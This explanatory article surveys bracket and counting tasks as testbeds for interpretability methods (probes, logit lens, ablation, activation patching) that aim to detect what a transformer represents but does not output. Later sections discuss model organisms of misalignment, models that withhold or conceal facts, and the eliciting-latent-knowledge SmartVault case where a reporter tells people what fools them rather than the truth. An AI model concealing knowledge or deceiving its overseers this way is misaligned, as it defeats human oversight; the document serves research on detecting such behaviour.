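# Bracket and counting tasks as tests for methods that detect what a model represents but does not output

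## Brackets, counters and how a network's internal state is read

Bracket and counting tasks are small formal exercises that researchers use to compare what a neural network represents internally with what it outputs. The network might have to continue a string of nested brackets legally, or say how many items a list contains. A few lines of code can compute the right answer at every symbol of the input, along with the running quantities behind it, such as how many brackets are open. This makes the tasks useful for testing detection methods, which here means procedures intended to show, from a network's internals, that it represents something it does not output. For most kinds of knowledge, there are no computed values to check such a result against. The values computed for brackets are correct for the string, but people disagree about how far they can also be used to check claims about what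 the network represents.

### Nested brackets

A string belongs to the Dyck language if its brackets nest correctly. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual recursive definition, in which a legal string is either empty or consists of an opening bracket, a legal string, the matching closing bracket and another legal string. To check a string, one reads it from left to right with a stack, a pile in which only the top item is accessible. Each opening bracket goes onto the stack, and each closing bracket removes the top one, which must be of the same type.

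The depth at a given point is the number of brackets on the stack, or the openings so far minus the closings so far. The stack top is the most recently opened bracket that hasn't been closed. Dyck-(k,m) is the version with k bracket types and at most m brackets open at once. Yao and colleagues justify this limit by noting that in human language, clauses set in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

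Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, illustrate depth with the string `([{}])`:

| Symbol just read | `(` | `[` | `{` | `}` | `]` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stack top | `(` | `[` | `{` | `[` | `(` | none |
| Legal closing bracket | `)` | `]` | `}` | `]` | `)` | none |
| May the string end? | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

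The next closing bracket depends on the top of the stack. The strings `([` and `({` both have depth 2, but the next closing bracket must be `]` in the first and `}` in the second, so a network that tracked only depth could not reliably predict it. A string can end only at depth 0, and if depth is capped at m, another bracket can open only when the depth is below m.

To end a string correctly, a network only needs to distinguish depth zero, where the stack is empty, from any other depth. A network that reliably finds the top of the stack, or detects that the stack is empty, can therefore close brackets and end strings without computing the exact depth. With a single type of bracket, by contrast, the type of the closing bracket is never in doubt, so the network only needs to determine whether any bracket is open.

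### Interleaved brackets

Shuffle-k drops the nesting requirement between types. Each of its strings interleaves k balanced strings, each with its own type of bracket, in any way that keeps the order within each. For instance, interleaving `ab` with `cd` gives six strings, from `abcd` to `cdab`. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) give `([)]` as an example of a legal Shuffle-2 string in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*. In a Dyck language, this string fails at the third symbol, a closing round bracket, because the bracket on top of the stack is square.

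One counter per bracket type is enough to check whether `([)]` is a legal Shuffle-2 string. The round counter runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square counter 0, 1, 1, 0. The string is legal because neither counter falls below zero and both end at zero. The string `])[(` has the same totals but is illegal, because its first symbol takes the square counter to −1. After `([`, either bracket may close next, so there is no need to track the order in which they opened, which is all a shared stack would add to the counters.

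Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, describe Shuffle-k as k separate stacks, and Singh (2026) follows them in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*. The description is correct but can mislead. A stack that holds only one kind of symbol contains no information beyond its height, so the "stack depth" in these two papers is a counter.

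Several symbols can often legally come next, so Bhattamishra and colleagues train their networks to output the whole set of legal next symbols. They consider a network to recognise a language only if it gets that set right at every step. Counting tasks for ordinary language models are less strict. The prompt contains a list or a passage, and the model has to state a total. The quantity of interest is the running count at each point, which never decreases.

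### The parts of a transformer

The networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer receives its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single brackets in a bracket model. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its position (Yang, Watson and colleagues, *The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025). Singh's bracket model uses vectors of 64 numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part.

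Attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It scores how well a token's query matches each token's key, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The token then receives the weighted average of the values. In the models discussed here, a mask restricts each token to information from itself and earlier tokens. A layer may run several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

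A construction by Bhattamishra and colleagues shows how these parts can count. Each opening bracket has the value +1, each closing bracket has the value −1, and a head attends equally to all the brackets so far. The head outputs the average of their values, which is the depth divided by the position. After `(()` the output is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or one third. An MLP block can then test whether the output is above or below zero, which is all that a language with one type of bracket requires. The network therefore checks the string using a quantity that is proportional to the depth at any one position but is not the depth itself.

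What ties the layers together is the residual stream, the vector that the network keeps for each token and to which every component adds its output. Writing h_ℓ for the stream after layer ℓ and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give it as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

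where h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. Because the layers only ever add, whatever one component writes stays in the stream until another writes something that cancels it. Leftovers from early processing can therefore sit in the vector long after anything needs them. At the end an output layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix W_U, which yields one score (a logit) per possible token, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities.

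### Reading the vectors: probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal vectors. The researcher runs the network on many strings, stores the vector h at each token, pairs it with the true depth there, and fits

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where W and b are the probe's own parameters and g is nothing at all if the probe predicts a number, or softmax if it chooses among classes. This is a linear probe. The network itself stays fixed throughout. If the probe predicts well on strings that it did not see in training, the quantity is decodable.

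A probe may predict depth accurately because the vector contains the depth, because it contains something correlated with depth, or because the probe computed the depth itself from simpler information in the vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much the probe itself contributes to its accuracy. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control labels. On vectors from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer had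 nearly the same accuracy on real parts of speech, 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5.

Hewitt and Liang's control has to be changed for brackets, because a language with two symbols, or twelve, has so few "words" that any probe could memorise their labels. Tiwari and colleagues, and Singh, scramble the depth labels instead. A probe cannot learn a rule from scrambled labels that applies to new strings, so control accuracy stays near chance and selectivity is close to the probe's accuracy minus chance. This control rules out a lucky score, but gives much less evidence than the original about whether the probe computes the answer itself.

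A probe for bracket depth can also exploit position. Each bracket in a Dyck string changes the depth by one, so depth is odd exactly when position is odd. A probe that recovered only a token's position could therefore rule out half the candidate depths. The problem is worse for a running count, which tends to climb steadily with position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes controls for a similar problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state, copied into another run, will correct that run's answer, and states early in a chain of reasoning do so more often than late ones. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by reading position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an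 average of 0.284 for the language model LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, since the network may represent the quantity in a form that a linear probe cannot decode. A more flexible probe might decode it, but Barez and colleagues warn that a flexible enough mapping can "find" a chosen structure even in a randomly initialised network. They advise preferring simple probes and running the same probe on random representations for comparison.

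The logit lens needs no training. It applies the network's own output layer to an intermediate vector,

logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ,

and so shows which token the network would favour if it stopped at layer ℓ. If a language model answers "six" and the lens shows "seven" in the lead some layers earlier, that is at least a reason to look further. The lens can display only what the vocabulary contains. A language model has tokens for numbers, while a pure bracket model has tokens for brackets and none for depth, so on such a model the lens can reveal a preference for `]` but never a 3. Intermediate vectors may also be in a different format from the one that the output layer expects, which makes early readings unreliable.

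The tuned lens corrects for differences in format between layers by learning a separate translation for each one, trained to match the network's final output. Barez and colleagues note that its readings can therefore resemble the final answer and obscure the intermediate steps. This is a drawback when looking for a correct value inside a network that gives a wrong answer. The Jacobian lens, a variant from 2026, translates each vector according to its average effect on the final layer.

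### Changing the vectors: ablation and patching

Neither a probe nor a lens interferes with the network, so neither can show that the network depends on what it reveals. For that a researcher has to change something and see what happens to the output. Ablation removes a component or a direction. If w is a vector of length one along which a probe reads depth, then

h′ = h − (w·h)w

subtracts from h its projection on w. With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4): everything along w is gone and the rest is untouched. The researcher puts h′ in place of h and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. Removing a random direction in the same way serves as the control, since any damage to a vector might hurt a little. Ablation can also target a link between tokens. Sharma and colleagues block one token's attention to one earlier token and call this attention knockout.

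If removing the direction w lowers accuracy much more than removing random directions does, that is good evidence that the output depends on information along w. It does not prove that the information is depth, because the direction may also carry other information. If accuracy does not fall, the network may not use depth, or it may keep a second copy elsewhere. A probe that chooses among many depths uses several directions, and removing one can leave the others intact. Some researchers therefore repeatedly fit a new probe to what remains and remove its direction too. Where a direction is removed also matters, because removing it just before the output layer tests only whether that layer uses it.

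Activation patching replaces information inside a network instead of deleting it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method. To apply it to brackets, an experimenter would choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as `([` and `({`, run the network on `([`, and save its internal vectors. The experimenter would then run the network on `({`, but overwrite the vector at one chosen layer and position with the saved one. If the network now closes with `]` where it would have closed with `}`, the patched vector carried the stack top in a form that the later layers use. Repeating this over layers and positions shows where the network holds the answer. The size of the effect is the difference in a score, such as the logit of the correct closing bracket, between the normal run and the patched one.

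The choice of inputs determines what patching can find. Both example strings have depth 2, so patching between them can't show how the network represents depth. Swapping vectors between `()(` and `(((` would vary the depth, but in both strings `)` is the correct closing bracket and the string can't end yet. The correct output is therefore the same for both, and the patch would reveal no difference, unless the cap on depth rules out another opening bracket after `(((`.

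The direction of copying also matters. Copying part of a run with the right answer into a corrupted run tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. If the output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone doesn't restore the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough, corrupting A doesn't change the answer because B still works. Real language models have such backups, and one study found that they made up for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed.

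### Decodable, causally used, withheld

A quantity is decodable if a probe can read it from the network's internal vectors, whether or not the network uses it. It is causally used if changing it changes the output in the way its meaning predicts. For example, if a model uses an internal count, raising that count from six to seven should make it output "seven". If the model only gets worse at the task, that is weaker evidence of use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places these claims on different rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, where evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Probes show associations, while ablation and patching show the effects of interventions, for the inputs tested.

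The most important claim for detection methods is that a model withholds a quantity or fails to express it. Evidence for this claim starts with a representation-output gap, where the correct value can be decoded from the model's internal state but the output is wrong or omits it. The value must be decodable on the same inputs where the output fails, which a probe's average accuracy over all inputs does not establish.

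Failing to express a value is also different from withholding it, although a probe's reading can look identical in both cases. A Dyck model with a readable depth never states that depth because its output has no symbol for a number. A language model that miscounts may hold the right total in a form that its later layers cannot turn into a word. Withholding implies that the value could reach the output and that something in the model's computation keeps it back. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, this is a counterfactual claim, on the top rung of the causal ladder, about what the model would have answered to the same prompt had its internals been different.

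Researchers who want to study withholding directly often build a model that does it. In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend, a model organism is a model built or chosen because it has a property researchers want to study, under conditions where the truth is known, much as biologists keep fruit flies to study heredity. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, argued for such models because there was hardly any strong evidence about the most worrying failures, especially systems that deceive their trainers. The AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) describes the work as creating models with various kinds of misalignment, then studying how the misalignment arises and whether training can remove it. Researchers can test a detection method on a model organism to see whether it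 finds the known property, and on a matching model without the property to count false alarms. Bracket models are trained only on legal strings, so the truth about each string is known without extra work, but any concealment would have to come from something other than that training.

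## Three views of what these tasks can test

If a probe reads the correct count from inside a model that outputs the wrong one, one possible view is that the probe detects unexpressed knowledge. A second is that the result shows little until a researcher finds out whether the model uses the count. A third is that both points are right but miscounting is the wrong problem to study, because the models people worry about use the facts they leave out of their outputs. Most of the premises for these views come from published research, which was mainly about how transformers count or match brackets. None of the researchers concluded that success on such a task validates a detection method, so that step is an inference.

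### A known answer makes a fair test

Tiwari and colleagues call formal languages a useful testbed because their mathematical properties are precise, which provides a well-defined quantity for a probe to detect. Sharma and colleagues chose the Dyck language because they could compute its hidden variables and check probes and interventions against them.

Three studies of language models add that the right answer is often inside a model that gets it wrong. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, had models count the letters in words, and concluded that they frequently compute the correct count but fail to output it. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, calls counting repeated words a "tractable test case" for telling a missing representation from one that never reaches the output.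 Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, writes that "the model knows the count". Together, these claims suggest the following argument:

1. The input fixes the true depth or count at every token, and a short program can compute it without looking at the network.
2. Some models output a wrong count for an input while their internal vectors for that same input carry the right one.
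3. With suitable controls, a researcher can rule out that the method found the number by guessing, by relying on position or by doing the counting itself.
4. A method that recovers a correct value from a model's internals, when the output lacks that value, has detected something that the model knows and does not express.
5. Therefore, recovering the right count from a miscounting model shows that a method can detect unexpressed knowledge.

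The main attraction of this argument is that a researcher can score the method precisely. They can generate as many inputs as needed, spread them evenly over the possible answers, and hold some back for the final test. A method that only returned the model's own wrong answer would visibly fail. Some of Venkatesh's larger models also answered correctly where a smaller one from the same family did not, which provides natural comparison cases.

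None of the researchers concludes that these tasks can test detection methods. Garcia describes probes as measurement tools, and all three counting studies use them to explain why models miscount. Datta and colleagues attribute the errors to late components that suppress the right answer, Venkatesh to a block that overwrites it, and Garcia to an output layer that barely reads the directions that encode the count. Garcia and Venkatesh both cite work by Collin Burns and colleagues on extracting "latent knowledge" from models without labelled examples, but neither tests such a method on counts. Tiwari and colleagues come closest to validating a method, because they also ran their probe on a transformer compiled from a known program to see whether the probe would find stack-like features.

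Premise 4 is the weakest because it assumes that if someone can recover a value from a model, the model knows that value. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) also find that the true count is usually still present inside models that answer wrongly, but they do not treat this as proof that the output layer uses the directions their probe reads.

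### A readable value may be idle

Sharma and colleagues agree that brackets are a good place to study what networks represent, but draw a warning from them: "decodability alone does not imply causal use". A network that finds the stack top can close every bracket correctly, so a readable depth might contribute nothing to its predictions. This suggests a more limited role for the tasks:

1. A network can carry a readable value that plays no part in its output.
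2. With brackets, a researcher can compute the value, interfere with it, and see whether the output depends on it.
3. If a method reports an idle value as something the model relies on, it has made a false detection, and the researcher can demonstrate this.
4. If a method reports a value that the model does use, this proves less, because a method sensitive only to readability would have given the same report.
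5. Networks that handle brackets equally well can differ greatly inside, so a success on one network may not repeat on the next.
6. Therefore, researchers can use these tasks to expose an unreliable method, but not to certify a reliable one.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) support premise 5 in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, which combines proofs with experiments on Dyck languages of limited depth. They found that training leads to very different solutions, and proved that a layer's attention pattern can be almost random without harming the network's predictions. They concluded that "myopic" methods, which look at one component at a time, such as a single head or weight matrix, can mislead. They say that their results do not contradict research that works out the whole circuit behind a behaviour. A probe on the residual stream reads the combined output of many components,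 so their criticism does not apply to it directly. Their more general point still applies, because good performance on brackets does not establish which internal mechanism the network uses.

Premise 4 is too strong if it covers every possible test. A researcher could assemble many networks, some that use depth and some that only carry it, and check whether a method reports depth only for those that use it. A method sensitive only to readability could not pass this test, so passing would be evidence in the method's favour. The premise holds for an ordinary probe, which returns a depth in both cases.

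A false detection on brackets may also be weak evidence of how often a method will go wrong on other tasks. Sharma and colleagues point out that closing a bracket depends on retrieving a single matching token, which may lead a network to attend to that token instead of combining several variables. They expect that the difference between what can be read from a network and what the network uses could be smaller in tasks that require combining variables.

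Requiring that the correct count determine the model's answer would also exclude every case of unexpressed knowledge, because the answer would then have been correct. A more sensible requirement is that the count affect something else the model does, or that it determine the answer on the inputs the model gets right. The original work on latent knowledge relies on the first of these ideas.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

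*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond using a camera and machinery too complicated for people to operate. A trained predictor takes the camera's footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good. The predictor must take the tampering into account to predict that footage accurately, and in this sense it "knows" about it.

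The natural remedy is to ask it. Developers could attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor's internal computation, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can supply reliable answers only for situations that people understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms.
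- The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the footage would believe, and outputs that.

The two reporters give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the developers most need the truth. Even if the developers label every training example correctly, both reporters fit those examples perfectly, so the data does not favour the translator. Translation may also be difficult because a predictor might model the room as atoms and have no single variable for "diamond". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

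Christiano and colleagues set a demanding standard for saying that a model gave a bad answer despite knowing better. The model must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and it must know that the answer is wrong. The best evidence that it knows is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while answering that the event did not happen. An appendix gives informal signs of knowledge: some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, this tracking improves the model's performance, and the model performs better on the particular input because of that same feature. Christiano and colleagues consider these signs strong evidence when they occur together, but not necessary conditions, and say that they have no formal definition of knowledge.

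Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, later defined the problem formally. They call a system honest if it accurately reports its beliefs, and use "latent" to mean hidden from whoever is asking the questions. In their example, developers ask a weather-reporting system whether the sun was shining, but have data only on temperature, rainfall and wind speed. They cannot check the answer directly, so they cannot directly reward a true one. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not cover methods that examine a system's internals, which is one reason to want such methods and ways to test them.

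### Miscounting may be the wrong kind of gap

The SmartVault's predictor relies on a fact that its reporter may leave out. A miscounting model seems different, which suggests this argument:

1. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge concerns a model that relies on a fact to do its task well, but answers questions as though the fact were false.
2. When a model miscounts, its answer is usually the only thing it does with the count, and the answer follows the wrong number.
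3. Nothing in the model's behaviour on that input therefore shows that it relies on the right number.
4. A method could succeed at reading an idle count and still miss a fact that a model relies on, particularly if the model represents that fact in terms unfamiliar to people.
5. Therefore, success on miscounting models is weak evidence that a method can elicit latent knowledge.

The 2021 report is about predictors like the SmartVault's, so this comparison is an inference from it. A miscounting model can easily meet two of the report's three conditions, since it may understand the question and its answer is plainly wrong. But there is no evidence that it meets the third, knowing that the answer is wrong. The right count doesn't improve its performance on that input either, since it still answers incorrectly. Christiano and colleagues do not treat their signs of knowledge as necessary, however,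 so someone could still argue that the model knows the count.

A small change would bring the counting task closer to the SmartVault. Suppose a model read a guest list, answered that it contained eight names, and then booked a table for ten, the correct number. The booking would show that the model relied on the right count while reporting a wrong one. Bracket tasks differ from the SmartVault in another way. The models rely on the stack top to choose the closing bracket, but nobody asks them about it, so they give no false answer.

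Counting also differs from the weather example because anyone can count the items in a list, whereas the sunshine is hidden from the developers. Counting may still be a usable test if researchers hide the counts from the method and use them only for scoring. An ordinary probe, however, is trained on the true counts, much like a reporter trained on questions that people can already answer. Good performance on those questions does not distinguish the translator from the simulator.

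The 2021 report also gives some support to testing on simple cases. It develops its ideas on toy examples, including one set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follows three known rules. It argues that a training strategy meant to work in general should not fail merely because a predictor works in a simple way. By the same reasoning, a general method for reading what models represent should be able to handle a bracket network. Failure there would count against the method, though harder cases would still need testing if it succeeded.

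### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether the model or the probe computed the value. A probe with access to traces of the individual list items might count them itself, just as the human simulator works from the footage without using the predictor's understanding. Knowing the true count does not resolve this, because the model's own count may be wrong. If a model represents eight when there are ten items, an accurate report of its internal state is "eight", and a probe that returns "ten" misreports that state even though it gives the correct count.

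Even if the value does belong to the model, the model may not use it. One test is to change the internal count on inputs the model gets right and see whether the answer changes to match. If it does, there is a better case for treating the count as knowledge on the inputs the model gets wrong. If the answer never follows the change, the probe may have found a value that the model doesn't use.

A method that succeeds on these tasks may still fail to detect concealed facts. Anyone who accepts miscounting as a fair test has to assume that a concealed fact would be readable in much the same way as a count that the model represents but does not output. That assumption could be false if learning to conceal a fact also changes how a model represents it. Counting errors alone cannot show whether this happens, so researchers also need to try the methods on models trained to conceal something.

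## What transformers trained on brackets represent

A transformer has no built-in counter or stack, and it processes all the symbols of a string in parallel. But researchers have found several ways it can track nesting depth, only some of which store the exact depth.

### Depth from an average

The simplest method is the averaging described earlier, in which an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing bracket as −1. For `(()(`, the result is:

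| Symbol just read | `(` | `(` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average so far | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At the last symbol the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the length, 4, gives the depth, 2. With one bracket type and no cap on depth, the network can skip this multiplication because the sign of the average is enough.

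In the first two columns, the average is 1 after both `(` and `((`, although the depths differ. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a transformer without position information therefore cannot solve the task when depth has a cap of 2 or more, because it cannot tell when the cap has been reached. Adding a special token at the start of every string solves the problem. This token adds 0 to the bracket total and 1 to a separate coordinate. After `(()(`, the averages over all five tokens are 2/5 for the brackets and 1/5 for the start token, and their ratio is the depth, 2. Wen and colleagues use this method to recover depth with attention spread evenly over the string.

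Bhattamishra and colleagues also looked for the average in trained networks. They trained small transformers on 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, then examined the smallest one that worked well on longer Shuffle-2 strings. It spread its attention evenly, and its value vectors for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. The coordinates of the attention output correlated at about 0.99 with depth divided by length, and different coordinates followed different counters. This is good evidence that training can produce the averaging solution, although it comes from a few networks chosen because they generalised.

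Other networks trained on the same language did not generalise as well. On Shuffle-2 strings of 101 to 150 symbols, a transformer with no explicit position information got every step right in 93.0% of strings. The figure was 63.3% for a transformer with a learned or fixed code for each position, and 3.8% for one with codes for relative distance. All three had scored 100% at the training lengths, so perfect accuracy there did not show that a network had learned a general method.

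### Depth as an address

With several bracket types, a network must also determine which type to close. Yao and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for Dyck-(k,m), because the network can use nesting depth to look up that type.

The first layer computes depth divided by position, as above. Its MLP block and layer normalisation then remove the division and convert each depth d into a point on a circle, at the angle

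θ(d) = arctan(d / (m + 2 − d)).

Each depth from 0 to m corresponds to a unit vector with its own angle. If u_i is the vector at position i, the dot product u_i · u_j equals 1 when positions i and j have the same depth and is less than 1 − 1/(10m²) otherwise. Attention can therefore compare depths, which it could not easily do if they were plain numbers.

In the second layer, the token at position i scores each position j up to and including its own as

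20m²(u_i · u_j) + j/n + 2o_j,

where n is the length of the string and o_j is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. A different depth costs more than 2 points, and being a closing bracket instead of an opening one costs exactly 2. The position term can recover at most 1. The winner is therefore the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is the stack top.

In `([{}`, the depths are 1, 2, 3 and 2. The last symbol has depth 2, so the lookup finds the most recent opening bracket with depth 2, which is `[`. The next closing bracket must match it, so it must be `]`. If the stack is empty, the lookup finds the start token, which counts as an opening bracket at depth 0, and the string may end.

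The second layer of this network needs the exact depth to find the stack top. But Yao and colleagues also give a construction that never computes depth. Each of its first m layers finds the nearest unmatched neighbours of every unmatched bracket and marks the pairs that fit together. Yang and colleagues illustrate the version for one bracket type with `(())(()())`. The first round marks the three innermost pairs, which leaves `()()`, and the second round marks those. A last layer checks that no bracket remains unmatched. This network uses neighbours on both sides, so it is better suited to judging whether a complete string is balanced than to predicting the next symbol, though Yao and colleagues say that each construction can be adapted to the other task.

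They also trained two-layer transformers on 16 bounded Dyck languages, with up to 128 bracket types and depths of up to 15. Accuracy at predicting closing brackets exceeded 99.9% at the training lengths and 94% on longer strings. These results show that the networks can learn the task, but not whether they use either construction.

Evidence about the mechanism came from attention maps, which show how much weight each token gives to every other. Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found maps compatible with a stack in networks that had a start symbol. Yao and colleagues saw their construction as an explanation for these maps, because the second layer of such networks often put nearly all its attention on the token at the top of the stack. They noted that this pattern became less systematic at greater depths.

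### Reading the counters with probes

Tiwari and colleagues looked for the depth itself instead of an attention pattern. They trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads on Dyck-1, which has one bracket type and no cap on depth, and on Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. They trained a separate probe for each counter on that layer's output vectors, using 8,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols for training and 2,000 for validation. The probes ranged from linear probes to six-layer networks. For the control, they randomised the depth labels.

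Even the linear probes were accurate, while the control probes stayed near chance. Singh tabulates the selectivity of the linear probes, meaning their accuracy minus that of the control:

| Language | Counter probed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | the only one | 48.8% |
| Shuffle-2 | first | 68.7% |
| Shuffle-4 | first | 83.6% |
| Shuffle-6 | second | 85.8% |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the rise to how often each counter changes. The Dyck-1 counter changes at every symbol, but each Shuffle-6 counter changes only about every sixth symbol, so it is easier to follow.

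The higher selectivity could also come from easier labels instead of a better record of depth. A counter that seldom changes tends to stay low. A Shuffle-6 string of 50 symbols contains about eight brackets of each type, so a typical counter cannot go above 4, whereas depth in a Dyck-1 string of that length can reach 25. The Shuffle-6 network already has to distinguish a counter at zero from one above zero, because that determines whether the bracket may close. A probe that detected only this difference and predicted a depth of 1 for every nonzero counter could be right much of the time on Shuffle-6 but would do much worse on Dyck-1.

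The control does not rule this out. A selectivity of 85.8% means that the Shuffle-6 control probe scored at most 14.2%. If a counter mostly takes one of five values, always guessing the most common value would score at least about 20%. A stricter test would compare the probe with that guess and with a probe given only whether the counter was zero.

We would expect the low selectivity for Dyck-1 if the network stored something like the average. A depth of 2 gives an average of 0.5 at position 4 but 0.04 at position 50, and a linear probe cannot multiply the average by the position to recover the depth. The network could instead store depth in a form that only a more flexible probe can decode. Selectivity alone does not distinguish between these possibilities.

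Another limit is that Tiwari and colleagues "do not make any claims about the causality of these stacks". They leave open whether the counters affect the output and whether the network has other representations that do the same job. Singh later investigated the first question with ablation.

### Many attention patterns for one task

Wen and colleagues asked whether training normally produces attention to the stack top. They began by asking what mathematical conditions the second layer's attention must meet for a two-layer transformer to predict Dyck strings perfectly at any length. To simplify the problem, they assumed that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket.

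A matched pair of brackets has no effect on which symbols may come next. For example, the legal symbols after `([{}` are the same as after `([`. The contributions of `{` and `}` to the attention output should therefore cancel.

Suppose that q is the last bracket read, and that an opening bracket a and a closing bracket b form a matched pair earlier in the string. Attention multiplies each bracket's value vector v by a weight proportional to exp(s), where s is the attention score that q gives to that bracket. The pair cancels if

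exp(s(a,q)) v(a) + exp(s(b,q)) v(b) = 0.

The value vectors v(a) and v(b) do not depend on q, so the equation can hold for every q only if s(a,q) − s(b,q) is constant. This is the balance condition. The scores themselves can vary widely as long as the difference within each matched pair stays fixed.

To prove that the condition is necessary, Wen and colleagues insert more and more matched pairs into a string. If each pair left a small remainder, the remainders would add up until they outweighed the contribution of the brackets still open, and the network could no longer predict which type to close. The proof assumes that every bracket contributes something to the attention output. For strings of limited length, they prove an approximate version, in which the remainder must shrink roughly as 1/N as the length N grows.

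Uniform attention satisfies the condition, because all its scores are equal and every difference is zero. To see how such a network could solve the task, give each combination of bracket type and depth its own direction in the vector. An opening bracket adds that direction, and its partner subtracts it. After `([{}`, the sum is

(round, 1) + (square, 2) + (curly, 3) − (curly, 3) = (round, 1) + (square, 2).

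The sum now lists every open bracket. The last symbol's vector supplies the current depth, 2, and the MLP block looks up which type is open at that depth. It finds `square` and predicts `]`. One vector contains the whole stack, but the attention map does not single out the top of the stack. Wen and colleagues also trained networks with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached more than 99% accuracy.

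To see whether ordinary training favours the stack-like pattern, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head transformers on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All of them predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but their attention maps were usually not stack-like and varied with the random starting point. The researchers compared the maps of 40 networks on the same string by summing the squared differences between corresponding attention weights. The average was 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for those without. Random attention maps gave 2.85, so the trained networks resembled each other only slightly more than random maps do.

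The maps varied less when the network was more constrained. The average variation fell to 0.24 when Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to give each combination of bracket type and depth a separate coordinate. Other first layers or learning rates produced visibly different maps.

The networks' accuracy was far from perfect on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, and networks that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. Penalising violations during training improved accuracy on long strings. The condition therefore helps predict how a network will generalise, but it gives little indication of where the network's attention will go, a point Wen and colleagues' slides summarise as "balanced != interpretable".

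### Reading one head or one matrix

An attention map that does not look like a stack is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks one. A map that looks meaningful can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy Dyck strings, and one single-layer transformer appeared to attend to closing brackets. This pattern had nothing to do with copying, which the network could do by passing each token straight through the residual stream.

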